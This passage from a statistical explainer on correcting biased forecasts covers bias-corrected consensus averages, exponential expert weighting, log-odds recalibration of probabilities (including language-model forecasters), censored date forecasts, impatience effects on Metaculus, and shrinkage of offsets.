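when the errors are normally distributed. For a single weight the cost falls below 3 percent only after more than thirty outcomes. With twenty sources there are nineteen weights to estimate, since the last follows from the others, and with fifty outcomes the cost is 63 percent.

Capistrán and Timmermann simulated twenty equally good forecasters over fifty periods. Regression weights that had to add up to one raised the mean squared error by 67 percent over the simple average, and unconstrained regression weights raised it by 79 percent. With two hundred periods, the increases fell to 11 and 13 percent. They also tried shrinkage, moving the estimated weights part of the way back towards equality. With fifty periods, the stronger of their two versions still had an error 32 percent above that of the simple average, compared with 79 percent without shrinkage.

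Mistakes in the weights do more harm when the sources' errors are correlated, because the best weights then depend on small differences between the sources. Suppose two unbiased sources have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 1.29 and −0.29, which give a mean squared error of 0.98, compared with 1.15 for equal weights. But if the reader mixes up which source is noisier and swaps the weights, the error is 1.67, so the loss relative to equal weights is about three times the gain from weighting the sources correctly.

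Skill also changes, so weights that were right for the past can be wrong for the next forecast. Capistrán and Timmermann found very little connection between poor past accuracy and leaving the survey, so a reader can't assume that weak forecasters will drop out or that long-standing members are skilled.

### Subtracting one bias from the average

Issler and Lima (2009), in *A panel data approach to economic forecasting*, proposed the bias-corrected average forecast, which keeps the equal weights and subtracts a single offset from the consensus. To see why this can be enough, let $m$ be the best forecast that anyone could have made with the information available, and $v$ the surprise that nobody could have foreseen, so that the outcome is $y = m + v$. Source $i$ forecasts $m$ plus its own bias and noise:

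$$f_i = m + b_i + u_i, \qquad e_i = b_i + u_i - v.$$

Averaging all the sources gives a consensus error of $\bar b + \bar u - v$. If the $u_i$ are independent, $\bar u$ shrinks towards zero as the number of sources grows, so subtracting the average bias $\bar b$ leaves only the surprise term, $-v$. Issler and Lima prove that the corrected average reaches the lowest possible mean squared error in the limit of many periods and many sources. Better weights can't improve on it in that limit because averaging has already removed the noise they would reduce.

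If the consensus forecast of inflation was too high by 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 points in the last four quarters, the estimated average bias is 0.4 points. If the sources next forecast 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 percent, the consensus is 3.0 percent, and subtracting the bias gives a corrected forecast of 2.6 percent. Issler and Lima also provide a test of whether the average bias is zero, so a reader can check whether a correction is needed.

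The reader has to estimate only one number, the average bias $\bar b$, but a large survey provides limited evidence about it because all the sources share the surprise $v$ in a given quarter. With $n$ quarters of data, the standard error of the estimate is at least the standard deviation of $v$ divided by $\sqrt n$, however many sources there are. If forty economists each forecast twenty quarters, their 800 errors provide only about as much evidence about their average bias as twenty independent observations.

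Capistrán and Timmermann's own method is slightly more flexible. They fit the Mincer-Zarnowitz line from the previous section to the consensus instead of to one source, so the corrected forecast is $\alpha + \beta\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the simple average. They designed it for surveys whose members come and go. Two economists may never have answered in the same quarter, which makes it impossible to calculate the correlation between their errors. In simulations that imitated this turnover, too few forecasters had a long enough shared record for the regression methods in about a third of the periods, so those methods fell back on the simple average. The corrected consensus needs only the average, so even an economist who has answered once can contribute.

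The method also did well in their simulations where every source forecast in every period, although correcting bias was only a small part of the reason. When half of twenty sources were biased, with fifty periods of data, the corrected consensus had 0.72 times the mean squared error of the simple average, compared with 0.98 times for weights in inverse proportion to past mean squared error. But in a similar simulation without any bias, the figure for the corrected consensus was still 0.75, so nearly all of its gain came from the slope, which rescales the average, rather than the offset. Feng Zhu of the Bank for International Settlements asked in *Discussion of "Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts"* (2010) whether the method improves both bias and variance.

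### A test on inflation forecasts

Slides for an earlier version of the work, Capistrán and Timmermann (2007), contain a test on forecasts of American inflation between 1979 and 2006. The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. Each method made its correction using only earlier quarters. The figures below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

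| Method | 1 quarter ahead, revised data | 1 quarter ahead, early data | 4 quarters ahead, revised data | 4 quarters ahead, early data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.877 | 0.903 | 1.151 | 1.146 |
| Corrected average, last 30 observations | 0.788 | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.926 |
| Corrected average, all past observations | 0.896 | 0.899 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Forecaster with the best past record | 0.937 | 0.876 | 1.053 | 1.092 |
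| Regression weights | 2.860 | 2.921 | 1.096 | 1.207 |
| Regression weights that add up to one | 4.499 | 11.480 | 1.070 | 1.113 |

Statistical agencies revise inflation figures for years after they first publish them. The columns with early data are a better guide to what a reader could have achieved, because the columns with revised data use the January 2007 figures, which nobody had when the forecasts came out. In the early-data columns, correcting the average forecast with the last 30 observations cut the error by 2 percent one quarter ahead and by 19 percent four quarters ahead. Based on the statistical test in the slides, the one-quarter gain could easily be luck, but the four-quarter gain probably isn't. Regression weights more than tripled the error one quarter ahead.

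Corrections based on only the last 30 observations did better than those based on the whole record in every comparison, probably because the economists' bias changed over those decades. The choice of window matters a lot, which is less encouraging. For forecasts one quarter ahead, with revised data, the correction based on the whole record was slightly worse than no correction.

The 2008 paper extended the test to 14 economic variables, including unemployment, industrial production and interest rates. It added a rule that corrects the consensus only if the fitted line improves the match with past outcomes enough to justify estimating two extra numbers. With this rule, the method beat the simple average for nearly half of the variables, mostly those where the consensus was clearly biased. The only other method that seemed able to beat the simple average was weighting forecasts in inverse proportion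 to past mean squared error.

According to the 2007 slides, correcting each source separately generally doesn't improve on correcting the average. Individual offsets did better in Ban and Mansour's data, but the weights there also favoured some analysts over others. Correcting the average is safer when individual records are short, but it can go wrong when the membership changes. If five of ten sources are 6 too high and the other five are unbiased, the average is 3 too high, and the reader learns to subtract 3. When the biased five leave, the average becomes unbiased, and subtracting 3 makes it 3 too low.

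### Weights that change after every outcome

A reader who follows sources for a long time can update their weights each time an outcome arrives. The best-known algorithm is exponential weighting, which grew out of work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth in the early 1990s. All sources start with equal weights. After each outcome, the reader multiplies every source's weight by $\exp(-\eta\,\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is the source's latest squared error, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

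$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta \ell_j}}.$$

Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 and two sources each start with a weight of 0.5. If they miss by 3 and 1, their squared errors are 9 and 1, and their weights become 0.31 and 0.69. If they next miss by 2 and 1, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75. A high learning rate soon puts nearly all the weight on the source with the best record, while a low one keeps the weights close to equal for a long time.

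*Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting* (Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues, 2021) explains that the main attraction of such methods for combining forecasts is a guarantee about regret, which is the total error of the combined forecast minus the total error of the best fixed combination in hindsight. For most of these algorithms, average regret per forecast goes to zero as outcomes accumulate. This requires no assumption about how the outcomes arise, as long as the errors stay within limits.

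Remlinger and colleagues applied a refined version to 13 stock-picking strategies over the years 1987 to 2016. The combination had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 2.82, slightly above the 2.74 of the best single strategy. Its worst monthly loss was 7 percent, compared with 16 percent for that strategy. An investor using the changing weights also wouldn't have had to know beforehand which strategy would turn out best.

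The guarantee is of limited use against directional bias because it only compares the combination with the uncorrected sources. Regret can be zero even if every source is 6 too high. In the example of A and B, the best fixed combination of the uncorrected forecasts has a mean squared error of 2.86, so matching it still leaves most of the avoidable error. A reader can address this by entering A twice, once as published and once with its running mean error subtracted. The corrected version gains weight if A's bias persists, while the published version gains weight if the bias disappears and the running mean is slow to follow.

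### Using biased sources only in certain conditions

Another difficulty with updated weights is that a source with a poor average record soon loses almost all its weight, even if it is occasionally the only one that is right. In *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026) found a way to keep such sources in use. They forecast temperatures at 33 weather stations, up to 84 hours ahead, between March 2020 and September 2023. Their sources included three weather models, each in a raw and a statistically corrected version, and five forecasts taken from a larger set of simulations.

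Four of those five forecasts were biased by design. One was the 10 percent quantile, which the actual temperature should fall below only one time in ten. The others were the 30, 70 and 90 percent quantiles. With ordinary updating, the weights of all four were soon near zero, as expected. Yet during an unusual cold spell, the 10 percent quantile may be the most accurate forecast.

Pfitzner and colleagues therefore trained a model (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) to predict the error of the combined forecast. Its inputs included the disagreement among the sources and how far each was from the temperature measured at the start of the forecast period. They activated the two low quantiles if the model predicted that the combined forecast would be at least 0.5°C too warm, and the two high ones if it predicted that the forecast would be at least 0.5°C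 too cold. Otherwise, they left all four out of the combination and kept their weights unchanged, so the quantiles lost no weight for days on which they would not have been used.

This reduced the root mean squared error from 1.24°C to 1.21°C, slightly below the 1.23°C of the best fixed combination in hindsight, which ordinary updated weights had failed to beat. The error that only 5 percent of forecasts exceeded fell from 2.53°C to 2.46°C. The method moved a large share of the weight onto the two low quantiles during a period in December 2021 at Chamonix in the Alps, when every other source was too warm.

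The improvement was only 2 to 3 percent, and it was statistically significant for about a third of the combinations of station and forecast horizon. The model that predicted errors was weak, with a skill score of 0.23 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. However, the starting point was already good, and weak predictions do limited damage because a quantile loses weight if the model often activates it wrongly.

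In effect, the biased quantiles served as an offset whose sign changed with the weather. Such an offset requires a lot of data. Pfitzner and colleagues didn't use any quantile for a station until the station had 100 past cases at the same forecast horizon, which takes a little over three months with daily outcomes but would take 25 years with quarterly ones.

### How many independent sources are there?

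Weights and offsets can both be right while the reader is still too confident in the result, because agreement among many sources looks like strong evidence even when they share most of their errors. If $N$ sources have equally large noise and every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average has the same variance as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources count as 1.8 and a hundred as 1.98. The number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case.

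Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured such correlations for three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors averaged 0.77, even though three different companies had built the models. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but 1.3 is the upper limit, $1/0.77$, for any number of such models. For three models, the formula gives 1.18.

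Both figures probably make the models look more alike than they are. An error here is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each says 50 percent plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between their errors is 0.86 because both errors include the result of the same toss.

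The human forecasters on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084, while the models' ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. As a rough adjustment, we can treat the human forecast as the best anyone could have made, so that 0.084 of the models' error is due to luck. Subtracting this from the models' shared and total variance leaves a correlation of about 0.5. Three models would then count as roughly one and a half independent ones, and no number of similar models would count as more than two. These models are from 2024, so the figure for current ones may differ.

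All three models also gave probabilities that were too high, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points, which a reader could subtract. But this correction would remove only about 7 percent of their mean squared error, because most of the error they share changes direction from question to question.

Language models may not be independent of human forecasters either. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' average errors across five subject areas, using questions that had resolved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In technology, both groups overestimated the probability of "yes" by about 25 points. With only five areas, and only 16 questions in technology, these results could be due to chance. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, though there were only 60 of those. Spiro attributes the early resemblance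 to human biases that the models learned from their training texts. If so, a reader who asks a language model to check a human consensus may get the same bias back and mistake it for confirmation.

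## How are forecasts stated as probabilities or dates corrected?

A reader can subtract a fixed offset from any forecast in cents or degrees, but a probability must stay between 0 and 100 percent. One of Spiro's language models gave probabilities that were 12 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 12 points from a forecast of 5 percent gives −7 percent, and rounding that up to zero treats an unlikely event as impossible. Subtracting 12 points from a forecast of 99 percent raises the chance that the event won't happen from 1 percent to 13 percent. The same correction matters much less for a forecast of 50 percent.

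### Recalibration on the log-odds scale

The usual remedy is to work with odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4, and 50 percent to odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a reader can add or subtract any number and still get a valid probability after converting back. Recalibration fits a straight line on this scale:

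$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{corrected}) = a + b \times \mathrm{logit}(\text{stated}), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a source overstates probabilities, with $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$. A forecast of 80 percent has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.886, which converts back to about 71 percent.

| Stated | $a=-0.5$, $b=1$ | $a=0$, $b=1.73$ | $a=0$, $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
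| 5% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70.8% | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

The intercept $a$ moves every forecast in the same direction, so it acts as an offset. The slope $b$ does not change a forecast of 50 percent. A slope above 1 moves other forecasts away from 50 percent, which suits an underconfident source, and a slope below 1 moves them towards it, which suits an overconfident one.

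A source can need both corrections, and they can cancel out for some forecasts. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, a forecast of 80 percent becomes 83 percent, while 30 percent becomes 15 percent. A reader who checked only the source's forecasts near 80 percent would think it well calibrated.

Logistic regression on a source's resolved forecasts estimates $a$ and $b$ as the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. It needs a lot of data, because a yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a figure in cents. Even if the reader knows that $b$ is 1, the standard error of $a$ is about $2/\sqrt n$ for independent events with probabilities near 50 percent. A shift of −0.5 is then two standard errors from zero after 64 outcomes. For events with probabilities of about 5 percent, reaching two standard errors takes about 340 outcomes.

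### Bias, information and noise

So far, noise has meant the error left after removing bias. With probabilities, this combines two problems, because a forecaster can know too little or can react to things that don't matter. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the two, using the example of someone predicting whether a fair coin will land heads twice.

Suppose a forecaster must give the probability that a fair coin lands heads on both of two tosses. With no information, the right forecast is 25 percent. A forecaster who learns the first toss should say 0 percent after tails and 50 percent after heads. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. If the forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the forecasts become 0 and 60 percent and average 30 percent, an upward bias of 5 points.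 Suppose instead that the forecaster knows the coin is fair but sees two tosses and doesn't realise that the second belongs to another game. The forecasts are then 100 percent after two heads and 0 percent otherwise. They still average 25 percent, but their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 moves with the outcome and 0.125 is noise.

For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event in a number $Z^*$ with a variance of 1. The event happens if $Z^*$ is positive. The forecaster relies on a different number, $Z$, and the three components are

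$$\mu = E[Z] - E[Z^*], \qquad \gamma = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*),$$

for bias, information and noise. Both numbers follow a normal distribution. The forecaster states the probability $\Phi(Z/\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and is unaware of any bias or noise. The model needs this assumption, because forecasters who knew their own bias and noise would correct for them, and their forecasts would look just like those of an unbiased, noiseless forecaster with less information. It also needs forecasts of many events, since bias and noise look alike in a single miss.

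The paper's formulas imply a recalibration line like the one above, with $\Phi^{-1}$ in place of the logit, which has nearly the same shape. For events that happen half the time,

$$a = \frac{-k\mu}{\sqrt{1-k\gamma}}, \qquad b = k\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1-k\gamma}}, \qquad k = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\delta}.$$

Without noise, $k$ and $b$ are both 1 and the correction is a pure shift. Noise makes $b$ smaller than 1, because reacting to irrelevant news makes a forecaster overconfident. If information $\gamma$ and noise $\delta$ are both 0.4 and there is no bias, a forecast of 80 percent should be corrected to 64 percent. Recalibration corrects the overconfidence but can't remove the noise. The recalibrated forecasts are only as good as those of a noiseless forecaster with information of $\gamma^2/(\gamma+\delta) = 0.2$, half the original amount.

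Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. The organisers had tried to improve forecasts by training people in probabilistic reasoning, having them work in teams, and identifying the best forecasters. Noise reduction contributed most to the improvement from all three, even the training, which was meant to reduce bias. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the paper, teams also gained information at short range and lost some bias at long range. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

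These findings come from people who were trying to be accurate and had little to gain from a particular answer. A company forecasting its own product's success may have far more bias relative to noise.

The same decomposition can be useful for language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained to forecast under different scoring rules with the untrained model they started from. Some of the trained models reduced squared error by similar amounts, but training with a logarithmic score removed a comparatively large amount of noise, while training with two other scores added noise and made up for it with less bias and more information. The total error alone doesn't show whether a model needs recalibrating or its repeated forecasts need averaging.

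### Correcting a language model that hedges

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built from language models. Several copies of a model search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and produces one forecast. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of that forecast by $\sqrt 3$, about 1.73, without any shift, as in the third column of the table above. This is a form of Platt scaling, the machine-learning name for recalibration with a linear function of the log-odds.

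Alur and colleagues added this step because language models hedge. In one of their examples, a model had to say whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50 metres freestyle a month later. It worked out that the record had a better than 99 percent chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknown risks. The correction would turn 97 percent into 99.8 percent. (The month included the Paris Olympics, so some caution was reasonable.)

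Researchers tested several corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, starting from the simple average of ten forecasts per question. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, also called the Brier score.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Learned on the same benchmark | Learned on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
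| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line on probabilities | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The fixed multiplier reduced the error by 5.6 percent. Learning the multiplier from the other questions in the same benchmark did only slightly better. Learning it from a different set of questions gave about half the improvement, so a correction that suits one set of questions may not suit another. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never slopes downwards, did worse than a single multiplier, probably because its flexibility let it fit noise.

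Alur and colleagues suspect that the hedging comes from the way developers train models on human ratings. That may be part of it, but superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) weren't trained that way, and the best multiplier for their median forecasts was 1.72, almost the same number. Combining forecasts can itself produce underconfidence. Suppose two people forecast whether two coin tosses will both be heads, and each sees a different toss. If both tosses are heads, each person correctly gives a probability of 50 percent, and the average is also 50 percent, although their combined information makes two heads certain. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää and colleagues point out that for this reason no weighted average of calibrated forecasts is the best way to combine them. Averaging treats disagreement between forecasters as noise, although it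 may reflect different information.

Stretching forecasts away from 50 percent makes those on the wrong side of 50 percent worse. If the event happens, moving a forecast from 60 to 67 percent lowers its squared error from 0.16 to 0.11, but moving one from 40 to 33 percent raises it from 0.36 to 0.45. Over many forecasts of 60 percent, the correction lowers the average squared error only if the events happen more than about 63.5 percent of the time, halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

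A multiplier alone also does nothing about directional bias, so correcting the high probabilities of Spiro's models would require an intercept too.

### Errors in dates

Subtracting years from a date runs into a similar problem, because a year's delay is serious for a forecast of six months and trivial for a forecast of thirty years. The log ratio compares the two waiting times, both counted from the day of the forecast:

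$$m = \ln\frac{\text{actual waiting time}}{\text{stated waiting time}}.$$

The log ratio is 0.69 for an event that takes twice as long as stated and −0.69 for one that takes half as long. A positive log ratio means the event came later than stated, so its sign is opposite to that of an ordinary error.

Suppose a source forecast waits of 1, 4 and 10 years for events that actually took 2, 6 and 11 years. The average log ratio of actual to stated waiting time is 0.40, so the correction multiplies the source's stated waiting times by $e^{0.40}$, or about 1.5. A stated 6 years becomes 9 years, and a stated 6 months becomes 9 months. Adding the average delay of 1.3 years to every forecast instead would turn 6 months into 22 months.

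### Events that haven't happened yet

Because this calculation uses only events that have happened, it makes forecasts look too late. Suppose a source predicts that each of five events will take 4 years. They actually take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, so the average log ratio is zero and the source has no bias. After 5 years, only the first three events have happened. Their average log ratio is −0.69, which wrongly suggests that events take half as long as the source predicts. Halving the source's next forecasts would make them much too early.

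This problem affects a recent test of language models. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to date scientific advances that had become public between January 2024 and March 2026. Each model's median forecast was too late, by 4 to 26 months. The researchers conclude that the models are too conservative about the pace of science. But the test could not include advances that had not happened by March 2026. A model that gave sensible dates for a long list of possible advances would also look too late if a researcher scored only the ones that had already happened.

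Some of the lateness may still be real. Wu and colleagues also asked the models about future events, including when AI systems would reach 83 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6 percent. A system passed 83 percent in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is better evidence because the question was still open when the models answered it. However, it is only one question, and open questions with surprisingly early answers resolve first.

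Survival analysis, which grew out of studies of lifetimes and machine failures, uses the unresolved forecasts too. An event that hasn't happened after 5 years gives a censored forecast, for which the reader knows only that the true waiting time is longer than 5 years. In the simplest version, the event has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, and its average waiting time is $\theta$ times the stated one. Let $x_i$ be the time waited so far for event $i$, divided by the stated time. An event that has happened contributes $\frac{1}{\theta}e^{-x_i/\theta}$ to the likelihood of the data, and one that hasn't contributes $e^{-x_i/\theta}$, the chance of having waited so long without it. If $k$ events have happened, the likelihood is highest at

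$$\hat\theta = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{k}.$$

After 5 years, the waits in the example are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 years, where the last two are for events that have not happened yet. Dividing the total of 17 years by the three events that have happened gives an estimated average wait of 5.7 years. The median of this distribution is 0.69 times its average, so the estimated median wait is 3.9 years, close to the source's 4. Including the waits for the two missing events corrects the mistake, even though nobody yet knows when those events will happen.

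The Kaplan–Meier method gives a similar answer without assuming a constant chance. It tracks the share of events still outstanding, which falls to 80 percent after 1 year, 60 percent after 2 and 40 percent after 4, so half the events have happened by year 4. The method can't estimate anything beyond year 5, when the data stop.

Both methods require a complete list of the source's forecasts, including those forgotten because nothing happened. They also require that at least one forecast event has happened. If none has ($k = 0$), the formula for $\hat\theta$ divides by zero, and the record gives only a lower limit on how late the source's dates are.

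### Why an impatient forecaster says "soon"

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, identify an incentive that pushes dates the other way, making them too early. A prediction of war within the year could be proved right next week, but it can't be proved wrong until the year ends. A forecaster who prefers early rewards therefore gains by overstating the chance of an early event, even under a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty.

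Their example is a best-of-three match that Alice leads by one game to nil. She can win it in the second game or the third, and the forecaster gets a reward based on squared error as soon as the result is known. Let $p$ be the true probability that Alice wins, $q$ the part of $p$ that comes from winning early, in the second game, and $r$ the forecaster's impatience, so that a reward after the second game is worth $1+r$ times the same reward after the third. For a stated probability $G$, the expected penalty is

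$$(1-p)\,G^2 + (p+qr)(1-G)^2.$$

The early win counts for more than its probability, so the second term contains $p + qr$ instead of $p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the forecast that suits the forecaster best:

$$G = \frac{p+qr}{1+qr}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 30 percent, of which 20 points come from an early win, and an early reward is worth half as much again as a late one. Then $qr$ is 0.1, and the forecaster states $0.4/1.1$, or 36.4 percent. A reader who knows $qr$ can recover the true probability by inverting the formula:

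$$p = G - qr\,(1-G),$$

which gives $0.364 - 0.1 \times 0.636 = 0.30$.

The formula multiplies the true odds by $1 + rq/p$. If the early part is always the same share of the total probability, impatience therefore adds a constant to the log-odds, and the right correction is a negative $a$ with $b = 1$. In the example, $a$ is −0.29.

The direction of the error depends on the question. If someone asks whether Bob will win, the forecaster understates the probability, because only a loss can settle the question early. When an event can happen or become impossible early, as when a candidate for chief executive might be appointed or die, the forecaster could have an incentive to overstate or understate the probability.

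Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of dates. If the true date is equally likely to be any time in the next 10 years and the forecaster discounts rewards by about 10 percent a year, the forecaster does best by giving a forecast with a median of 3.8 years instead of 5. As impatience grows without limit, the forecaster puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment. Public attention can have the same effect as impatience. Hoga and Lehmann compare their result with earlier work on the "forecaster's dilemma", in which people look back at forecasts mainly after a disaster, so forecasters who always predict disaster get the credit.

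### The evidence from Metaculus

Metaculus awards reputation points soon after a question resolves, so an early event brings an early reward. It scores forecasts by a logarithmic rule, which leads to the same formula for $G$. Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from the site by hand. In 775 of them, the answer would arrive on a set date, as with an election. Another 798 were open-date questions about events that could happen early but couldn't be ruled out early, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land route between Russia and Crimea before 2024. They dropped 35 others that didn't have to have an answer by August 2024, because keeping them would have brought in too many events that happened surprisingly early.

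If impatience distorts forecasts, the same person should give higher probabilities on open-date questions than on fixed-date questions about equally likely events. Hoga and Lehmann tested this on the 202 forecasters who had predicted at least 40 events of each kind. For each person, they fitted one straight line from stated probabilities to observed frequencies for fixed-date events and another for open-date events, then averaged the results. They also reweighted the questions by topic, because elections have fixed dates and new technologies mostly don't. These are the average forecasts that the fitted lines imply:

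| Observed frequency | Fixed-date events | Open-date events |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

Events that happened 70 percent of the time drew average forecasts of 79 percent when they could occur early, compared with 70 percent when the date was fixed. The difference was far too large to be chance, and it hardly changed when the topic weights were applied or only one forecast per person and question was kept. The 36.4 percent in the first row matches the earlier example by coincidence. The impossible 100.4 percent comes from fitting a straight line to probabilities, which fails near 1 for the same reason that subtraction does. Hoga and Lehmann considered logistic curves, but these fitted many individual records much too closely.

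The overstatement is therefore well established for these questions, but its cause is less certain. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish impatience from a cognitive bias specific to open-date questions. They favour impatience because the error seems to reverse when the question is reversed. On 197 questions, mostly about sports competitions, where the event could be ruled out early but couldn't happen early, forecasts tended to be too low, though the pattern was less clear. They think it implausible that a cognitive bias would depend on which way round the question is asked.

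That argument works against a general tendency to say yes, but not against a tendency to expect things to happen too fast. Someone with the second tendency would overestimate the chance of a war this year and underestimate the chance that a team avoids being knocked out early.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by ordinary impatience, since the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Under the formula, the average forecast moves from 51.6 to 57.7 percent only if an early reward is worth at least 28 percent more than a late one. Over 118 days, that is equivalent to valuing a point today about twice as much as a point a year from now. Discounting at 10 percent a year would move the forecast by less than one percentage point. People may be that impatient about reputation points. Because most people like to be honest and many don't notice the incentive, Hoga and Lehmann suspect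 that forecasters who cared only about their score would exaggerate even more. But a cognitive bias could account for much of the gap.

The cause of the distortion hardly matters to a reader who only wants to correct forecasts from the same people on similar questions, but it does matter for forecasts over years or decades. If the cause is impatience, the distortion should grow with the horizon, as Hoga and Lehmann expect. If it is a cognitive bias, the distortion might grow, shrink or stay the same. This can't be tested with their data, because most of the long-range questions on Metaculus have not resolved. Sorting the resolved questions by how long they took would bring back the selection problem, since the questions that resolved quickly would include the events that came surprisingly early.

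Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies. A tournament could give larger rewards for later outcomes, but the organisers would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. Removing rewards would remove that incentive to misreport, but also much of the reason to be accurate, and forecasters would still have their reputations to consider. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether an event will have happened by a set date and give no reward before then, although the public could still praise an early success. The fourth remedy is to correct the forecasts afterwards, which requires knowing exactly how forecasters misreport. They warn that the size of the effect on Metaculus probably won't be a useful guide elsewhere, because it depends on the horizon and on how impatient the forecasters are. Applying the formula to a company's stated date for advanced AI would mean guessing both $q$ and $r$.

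## What can be done when a source has few or no resolved forecasts?

With only three resolved forecasts and noise of 20 points, the average of a source's past errors typically misses its true bias by about 11.5 points. A source forecasting something for the first time has no errors to average. The reader then has to learn about the bias from the records of similar sources or from comparisons that don't need an outcome.

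### Shrinking the offset

Shrinkage pulls an estimate based on few observations towards a prior value. For an offset, that value comes from a bias prior, which is a probability distribution for the source's bias that the reader sets before looking at the source's own record. Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The source has $n$ resolved forecasts with an average error of $\bar e$, and its noise is independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate of the bias is then

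$$\hat b = \frac{n\bar e/\sigma^2 + m/\tau^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = k\,\bar e + (1-k)\,m, \qquad k = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

This is the inverse-variance rule again, applied to the record and the prior instead of two sources. The prior carries as much weight as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ observations.

If a source's noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 carries as much weight as four observations. With three errors averaging +15, $k$ is 3/7 and the offset is 6.4. With thirty errors and the same average, $k$ is 30/34 and the offset is 13.2. The table adds a second prior, for a reader who expected this kind of source to be 10 points too high.

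| Resolved forecasts, averaging +15 | Offset, prior mean 0 | Offset, prior mean +10 | Remaining uncertainty about the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 13.2 | 14.4 | 3.4 |

The two readers start 10 points apart and end about 1 point apart.

In this example, three errors are worth using only with shrinkage. If the biases of such sources have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, making no correction adds 100 to the mean squared error on average. Subtracting the raw average of the three errors adds 400/3, or about 133, while subtracting the shrunken offset adds about 57.

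The spread of the prior matters as much as its mean. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the same three errors give an offset of 2.4, and with a standard deviation of 20 they give 11.3. A reader with a short record therefore has to estimate how much such sources differ from one another.

### Ten forecasts can be one observation

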